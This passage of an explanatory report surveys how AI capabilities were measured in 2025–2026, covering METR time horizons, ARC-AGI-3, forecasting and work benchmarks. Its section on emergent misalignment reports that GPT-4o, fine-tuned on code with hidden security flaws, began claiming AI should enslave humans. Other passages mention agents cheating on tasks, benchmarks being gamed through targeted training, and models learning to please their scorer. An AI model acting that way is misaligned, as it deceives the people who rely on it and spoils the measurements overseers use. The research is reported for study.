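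The index also can't show that progress is even, because it assumes a single scale. In a 2025 analysis called "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness", Greg Burnham of Epoch looked at what remained after removing the main factor. The largest remaining pattern separated models that were relatively good at agent tasks but weak at images and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first profile, which is why he called the pattern "Claudiness". The split probably reflects what each company chose to work on, as one would expect if abilities depend on training for them.

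### How METR measures time horizons

An index number is hard to relate to work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* goes as follows:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
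2. It averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same shape as Epoch's:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

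Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR's average value for β is about 0.6. With that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It should succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, usually finishing much faster than a person would. Its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's abilities were uneven even within software. It had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

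METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

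The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In March, METR explained that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models mastered its tasks (METR, 2026). Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

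By November, METR had added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes this result as about a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

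The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. METR may also have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate, but this has not been tested.

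Critics have also questioned what a doubling means. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving, so a developer could raise its models' measured time horizons by training on a few kinds of cybersecurity or machine-learning problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the recent growth, which has been in the harder range.

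### Different fields, different horizons

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in several fields, not just software. In science questions, mathematics contests and coding, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling much more slowly, around every 20 months.

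Computer use lagged by a steady amount of time, whereas driving was falling further behind because its horizon doubled more slowly. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. If both fields double every four months, the lag stays at about two years. A field that doubles every 20 months would need more than nine years to reach the faster field's current horizon, which would keep growing in the meantime.

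These estimates are rough. METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks and had to assume the value of β. In the computer-use test OSWorld, about three quarters of the failures in one analysis came from inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon may have reflected inadequate tools more than poor planning. Questions about long videos were barely harder than questions about short ones, so a time horizon was not meaningful for them.

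METR found no slowdown in growth in any field it examined. But the sample favours fields where AI does well, because researchers tend to build benchmarks that are cheap to run and easy to score. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from the data.

Horizons are also shorter on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes for Google's, while the chart-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam, an author and investor, inferred the longer figures from Epoch's index instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its existence is much less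 uncertain, since OpenAI itself reported, according to Faisal, that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

### Training on mathematics or code

Researchers use experiments to test whether one skill *causes* improvement in another. They train copies of the same model on different data, then compare them on tasks that the training left out.

Including code in pretraining seems to improve a model's other abilities. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Compared with training on text alone, the best mixture produced relative improvements of 8.2% in ordinary-language reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge. These gains were much smaller than the improvement in coding itself, which was about twelvefold. Too much code was harmful because it displaced the text from which a model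 learns facts.

Training models on mathematics has had mixed effects on their other abilities. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published models trained to reason, and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They used either imitation of a larger model's worked solutions or reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer.

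Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement also improved at other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions and coding, and mostly kept its general abilities. Imitation often made the model worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. It also moved the model's internal activity much further from the original than reinforcement did.

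Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning transfers to some fields better than others. They collected 92,000 problems in six fields and trained models on one field at a time or on a mixture. Mathematics, coding and science improved readily even when the training problems came from another field. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model trained on them directly. They attribute the difference to pretraining, which they say covers mathematics, coding and science heavily and the other fields lightly. If so, reinforcement learning in one field mostly draws out skills that a model already has in another, and it will help less with work that rarely appears in text.

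### Why reinforcement learning transfers better

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning by changing the rules after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". All training began from the same version of an 11-billion-parameter model. The figures are for the text-only versions of the tasks.

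| Test with changed rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Imitation failed badly under the new rules, because the model kept producing the kind of answer it had copied even when the instructions required a different one. Reinforcement learning transferred to the new rules, but the gain in the card game was only 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning also needed some imitation first, because the original model couldn't reliably produce answers in the required format.

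The title of the paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* overstates the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning (RL). Later in 2025, Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues found that much of SFT's failure came from using the same instructions in every example. When they varied the instructions and included worked reasoning, models trained with SFT handled changed rules about as well as those trained with RL.

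Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT offered a more basic explanation that year. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so training tends to find a solution close to what it already does. Imitation trains the model on someone else's answers, which can move it further from its original behaviour. They found that the further a model's behaviour moved on the new task, the more of its old abilities it lost, whichever method they used. In a small artificial problem, they chose imitation examples that would move the model as little as possible, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

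This is a good reason to think developers can add skills without damaging old ones. Goldfeder and colleagues raised such damage as a problem with training on many tasks. It is a much weaker reason to expect new skills to appear on their own, because a model that stays close to its starting point keeps its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### Tasks whose answers are hard to check

All these experiments rewarded answers that a computer could check, and nearly all tested transfer on tasks with such answers too. The more important question is whether the gains extend to work such as writing, advising or choosing a research project.

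Early evidence suggested that abilities might not rise together. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, human judges strongly preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some ordinary writing tasks. When Epoch AI later looked for an acceleration in AI progress, it found one on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks might not have sped up as much.

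METR's November report included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI systems that METR might use in its own research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was nevertheless rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few judgement-based tasks to estimate a growth rate.

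Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that critics mistake models' weaker performance on such tasks for slow improvement. On a legal benchmark built to resemble real assignments, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Over the past three years, models' ratings of more than a thousand philosophical and conceptual arguments have also moved steadily closer to experts' ratings. Todd's distinction between performance and rate of improvement is right, and it also separates computer use from driving in METR's data. But Todd's examples come from benchmarks, so they leave out tasks that nobody has found a way to score.

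Gains on hard-to-check tasks also don't prove transfer, because developers can train on such tasks directly. Adithya Bhaskar, Xi Ye and Danqi Chen did this in 2025 with two small models. The models reasoned before answering open-ended requests, and a separate model trained on human preferences supplied the reward. They scored three to seven points higher on three tests of conversation than with the standard training method, with smaller gains in creative writing. Much of the recent progress on hard-to-check tasks may have come from such direct training. Its weakness is that a model may learn to write answers that only look good to the model that scores them.

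### Robots that learn from other robots

Robots provide a cleaner test of transfer than language models because researchers know which machine produced each piece of training data. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. Most of the robots were arms, but their joints, grippers and cameras differed.

At five laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the same model did worse than one trained only on data from that laboratory's robot. A much larger model, with 55 billion parameters, largely avoided this problem, which suggests that Gato's weak results were partly due to its small size.

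The most convincing result came from removing data. The researchers tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in recordings of a different robot but not in its own. It succeeded 27.3% of the time with its own data and 75.8% with the pooled data. When they removed only the other robot's recordings from the pool, success fell to 42.8%. The robot had therefore learned skills from the other robot's data, which a correlation between models could not have established. The skills were still closely related, such as putting an object on top of a cloth instead of next to it, and somebody had demonstrated each of them on a robot arm.

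### Emergent misalignment

One striking case of narrow training with broad effects concerns behaviour more than ability. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

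Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. So the flawed code alone did not cause the change, and the model seems to have learned something closer to "behave like someone who would secretly do this". OpenAI researchers later found internal activity in such models that resembled a malicious character, and training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

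This is strong evidence that a model's behaviours share internal mechanisms and that training on one task can change how it acts on almost any other, but it is weak evidence that abilities spread in the same way. GPT-4o's pretraining data already contained many descriptions of villains. Training on 6,000 examples changed which character it played, without teaching it anything new about the subjects on which it gave hostile answers.

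## Tests on unfamiliar and uncertain situations

Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to test how AI systems handle tasks their developers did not anticipate. Leading models scored under 1% on its third version in March 2026, and by November several scored above 97%. Other tests require systems to predict future events, or measure whether a system keeps a skill after moving on to other work.

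### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same format, in which numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
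0 3 0     0 0 0      5 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 7
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 2  →  0 0 0      4 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 3 0      0 0 0     5 0 2      0 0 0
```

Each coloured cell drops to the bottom of its column, so the answer has 4 0 7 in the bottom row and nothing above it. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each has its own logic. Solving them requires only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting, and no language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

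Between 2019 and 2024, language models improved at nearly everything else but remained poor at these puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. In 2024 the contest record rose to 53.5% thanks to test-time training, which retrains a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, made the next large advance in December 2024.

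ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more steps per puzzle. In a harder version of the puzzle above, cells might fall only if they touch a marker, in a direction set by the marker's colour. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

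Some of that improvement probably came from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, suspects that developers' training data included huge numbers of them, whether or not anyone intended this. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes one sign of such training. Models receive the puzzles as numbers that stand for colours. The prompt did not explain which number meant which colour, but Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

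### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts.

One of the public games, cd82, involves a bucket of paint. One key rotates the bucket and another dips it. A picture in the top-left corner is the target, so the player has to turn the bucket the right way before dipping it. Nobody tells the player any of this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the rotation by its fourth move and the dipping by its sixth, but never combined them into a plan, and scored zero.

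In the grid puzzles, the solver sees all the evidence at once, but in ARC-AGI-3 it has to gather the evidence, work out what counts as winning, and correct its plan when something unexpected happens. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so the solver also has to remember what it learned a few minutes earlier.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They considered two of their own games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the designers deliberately made the private ones harder and different in kind.

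### Human testing and action efficiency

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game, and 486 people tried 414 candidate games. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which is true of people collectively but not of a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the player finishing the game. All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. A system that completed every game would do far better than the average participant.

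The score also depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level it completes:

Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the median number among people who finished the level. If the median is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that matches the median on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

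Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error. The best entries in a 2025 trial competition tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58% that way. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score, so the measure reflects how much experience a system needs rather than how much computing it uses. The median is also a fairly demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who gave up on the level.

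### Results from March to November 2026

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records from these two models and found the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. The models identified what an action did but not why it mattered, or mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Frogger. Sometimes a model passed the first level by luck, then applied a wrong theory to the second.

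Progress after that was very fast. The standard-harness scores from October and November come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest come from ARC Prize.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own harness features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
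| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's harness features switched on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected a gap in action efficiency between people and AI to remain even after AI could finish the games.

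Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it made up as it played. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 referred to the colours of two moving parts. At least for small worlds with fixed rules, this looks much like the world model that LeCun says language models lack.

Some models did well on the grid puzzles but poorly on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.8%. Exploring an unfamiliar environment therefore seems to be a partly separate ability from finding a rule in a set of examples, and in late 2026 it was still mostly limited to the most expensive models.

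Astra is also expensive to use. Its 62.7% run cost $26,098 and its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $475 and $342 for each of the 55 games in that part of the benchmark. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for finishing.

### The dispute over harnesses

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a turn works roughly like this:

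1. The model receives the current screen and a record of its earlier moves and notes.
2. It reasons in private, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness carries out the action and discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest part.

OpenAI's version keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. When the record gets too long, the model condenses it into a summary instead of losing the beginning. ARC Prize calls this setup the Provider Adapter.

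OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. Its staff found that the model was working out each game from scratch after every move, because it could see its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's models retain their reasoning both in training and in the products it sells, so the company considers a test that removes it unrepresentative.

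ARC Prize holds that a general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that one minimal interface for every company is the fairest basis for comparison. It also had evidence that elaborate harnesses can produce misleading scores. Researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to build a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game. On a further game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

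That evidence is a good reason to distrust harnesses designed around the games, but a weaker objection to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for playing them. Any developer can switch on the same features for any task, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. The higher score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do in practice. The lower score suggests that the model doesn't reliably write down what it will need later.

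Retained reasoning may not be the whole explanation, though. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. If that setting turns off private reasoning, there was nothing to retain, and the handling of long records must account for much of the gap.

For comparisons between models, it matters more that both scores come from the same harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6.2 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the fair comparison still shows an enormous improvement in two months. The ranking also depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats Astra by 11 points on the standard one but loses by two when each model uses its developer's features. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

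### Offline systems and purpose-built solvers

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition that allows no internet access during the evaluation, so entrants can't use GPT or Claude, and they must publish their code to win a prize. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% in the results announced on December 4, 2026, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

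*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, a system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on that processor. An agent tests each guess about a game's rules with a short burst of actions, then saves the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and any useful code. The system is not trained on the test games. Frieder concludes that the result came from many design choices rather than any single one.

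These results show that strong performance on unfamiliar games doesn't require a giant commercial model, but they don't establish that the systems themselves are general. Frieder's system starts from a general language model, but a person built its routine for exploring games, which would be little help with other tasks, such as preparing a tax return. ARC Prize warns in its technical report that a score like this partly measures the designers' intelligence. But in its account of the June leaders, ARC Prize notes that Tufa Labs found hand-crafted tools counterproductive and instead credited better base models and the ability to handle images.

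CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, has no training before it is given a puzzle. It learns from that puzzle alone and starts from scratch on the next one. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By Chollet's standard, it learns from very little experience. But it can only do grid puzzles, and efficient learning has to cover a wide range of tasks before it amounts to general intelligence.

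A fairer test of a purpose-built solver is to try its method on something else. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports such a test of AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for far less than a cent each. A second version rediscovered known differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. As with AlphaZero, the method was general, but each version did only one kind of task.

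### ARC Prize's reasons for not calling it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that beating the benchmark would not prove that a system had reached AGI. In September, it called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI.

Its main reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite goal, and all the games share one format. Real situations often have none of these features. A new manager may have to choose the goal, act on unreliable information, and wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

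Failing at games that ordinary people can learn in minutes is good evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Success shows only that it has overcome this particular weakness, so no ARC-AGI score, however high, could settle whether AGI has arrived. Because other weaknesses may remain, it is less unfair than a sceptic might think for ARC Prize to move the target whenever AI hits it. The technical report itself describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". The next version, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, according to Faisal.

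Astra's results on other measures were mixed. TNW reports that it scored 61 on an index of many tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, but it scored higher than every earlier model on Epoch AI's index. The eightfold gain on unfamiliar games may therefore have been partly specific to games. Developers could have trained on many similar games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles.

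### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests include the uncertainty that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. In ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, models estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest are generated automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

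The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Lower scores are better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the Institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

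The Institute announced in July 2026 that AI models had probably matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares several systems with the superforecasters and finds no statistically significant difference. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. This does not show that they are equal, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

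The human baseline is the larger problem. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters haven't taken part since answering their questions in 2024. The Institute therefore has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and that estimate gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. In a separate tournament with live human competitors, on events from January to May 2026, a team of ten professionals still beat the bots.

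Forecasters can also do well on the market questions by copying the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that none had clearly beaten the price they were shown, while 442 had done worse. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore show that a system follows the crowd's forecast, which is useful but isn't the same as independent judgement.

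As with ARC-AGI-3, the model is only part of the system being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical AI superforecaster as a leading general model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Such systems are good evidence that general models can weigh uncertain information about many subjects. But they are given their questions, each with a fixed date and a clear way to settle it. Running a business, which AI agents have also tried, requires noticing which questions matter and acting on the answers.

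### Learning that lasts

A player finishes most ARC-AGI-3 games within minutes, and what Astra learns in one game doesn't help in the next. Continual learning, by contrast, means keeping new skills for much longer and adding to them after the developer has finished training. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain test, which reflected its lack of continual learning.

Developers have tried two main remedies. The simpler one leaves the model unchanged and uses the harness to save notes, examples or programs for later. Brockman defends this approach. The other updates the model's parameters as it works. Test-time training already does this for a single puzzle, but the systems that use it normally discard the changes afterwards.

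*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gives both approaches the same test, in which a system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 of the ARC-AGI-1 rules. A rule appears a few times, disappears for about 30 puzzles, then returns with a new grid, so the system benefits from remembering the rule but not from memorising answers. It receives one penalty point for each example it requests and each wrong answer, and 16 if it never solves the puzzle.

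At the end, the researchers stop all further learning and give the system 100 new puzzles with the old rules and 100 with rules it has never seen. They compare its spending with that of an identical system whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. If the forgetful system spends eight points per puzzle and the other spends two, learning has saved 75%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the savings were as follows:

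| What the system kept | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | Little or none |
| Examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A working program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Updated parameters | 57% | 29% |

The model's own notes did not help, and storing the examples worked much better. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, saved 74% on the old rules when instructed to check and store a program for each one, but only 12% when left to take notes as it liked. Neither saving carried over measurably to new rules. Notes can preserve a solution, as Brockman says, but in this test they did not make either model better at learning.

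Updating the parameters improved performance on new rules. The gain grew when one system learned from two or four users at once, each with different puzzles, which is encouraging for companies whose systems could learn from millions of customers. But both models are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and a stronger model might write more useful notes. Lenton and colleagues have only preliminary results for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the harder versions of the test.

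Qwen also had a great deal of help in reaching 29%. It learned by imitating the replies that GLM-5.3 Flash gave in the same situations, rather than from its own successes and failures, and GLM had expert guidance that Qwen never saw. The researchers also tried methods without a stronger teacher, in which the model learned from rewards or from its own improved answers, but these failed. New employees get help from colleagues too, but they also learn from their own mistakes, as a system that is better than every available teacher would have to do.

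## Trials in real work and in the physical world

In paid work, a client decides whether the result is good enough, whereas puzzles and forecasting questions have definite answers. Three research groups have tested AI on work that people do for a living, and the scores differ enormously between groups, even for the same model. Companies have also let AI agents run real shops. Robots have started to do chores in unfamiliar homes, though far less reliably than AI does office work.

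### Three tests of paid work

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes these occupations as "predominantly digital" jobs. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. In one task, the model acts as a police department's firearms training coordinator and writes a report for the chief on buying new rifles.

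The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

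Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields | 11 tasks in five areas |
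| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who don't know which work is the AI's | Human evaluators, who compare the AI's work with the freelancer's | Epoch AI, by the standards for its own staff |
| What the score counts | Comparisons that the AI wins or ties | Projects on which the AI's work is at least as good | Requirements that the AI's work meets |
| First result | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 65% (October 2026) |
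| Later result | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | No model up to standard (November 2026) |

Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the first GDPval result in the table. OpenAI's models then improved quickly. Towards AI's *TAI #183* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties count in the AI's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and the two sides split the rest evenly, it would score 60%, still well below GPT-5.5's result.

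Some of the progress on GDPval may be specific to its public tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, tested five models on those tasks and on an extended set of its own. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%, while Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on Mercor's. Greater difficulty alone would explain the lower scores more easily than the change in ranking. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that developers need fresh tasks.

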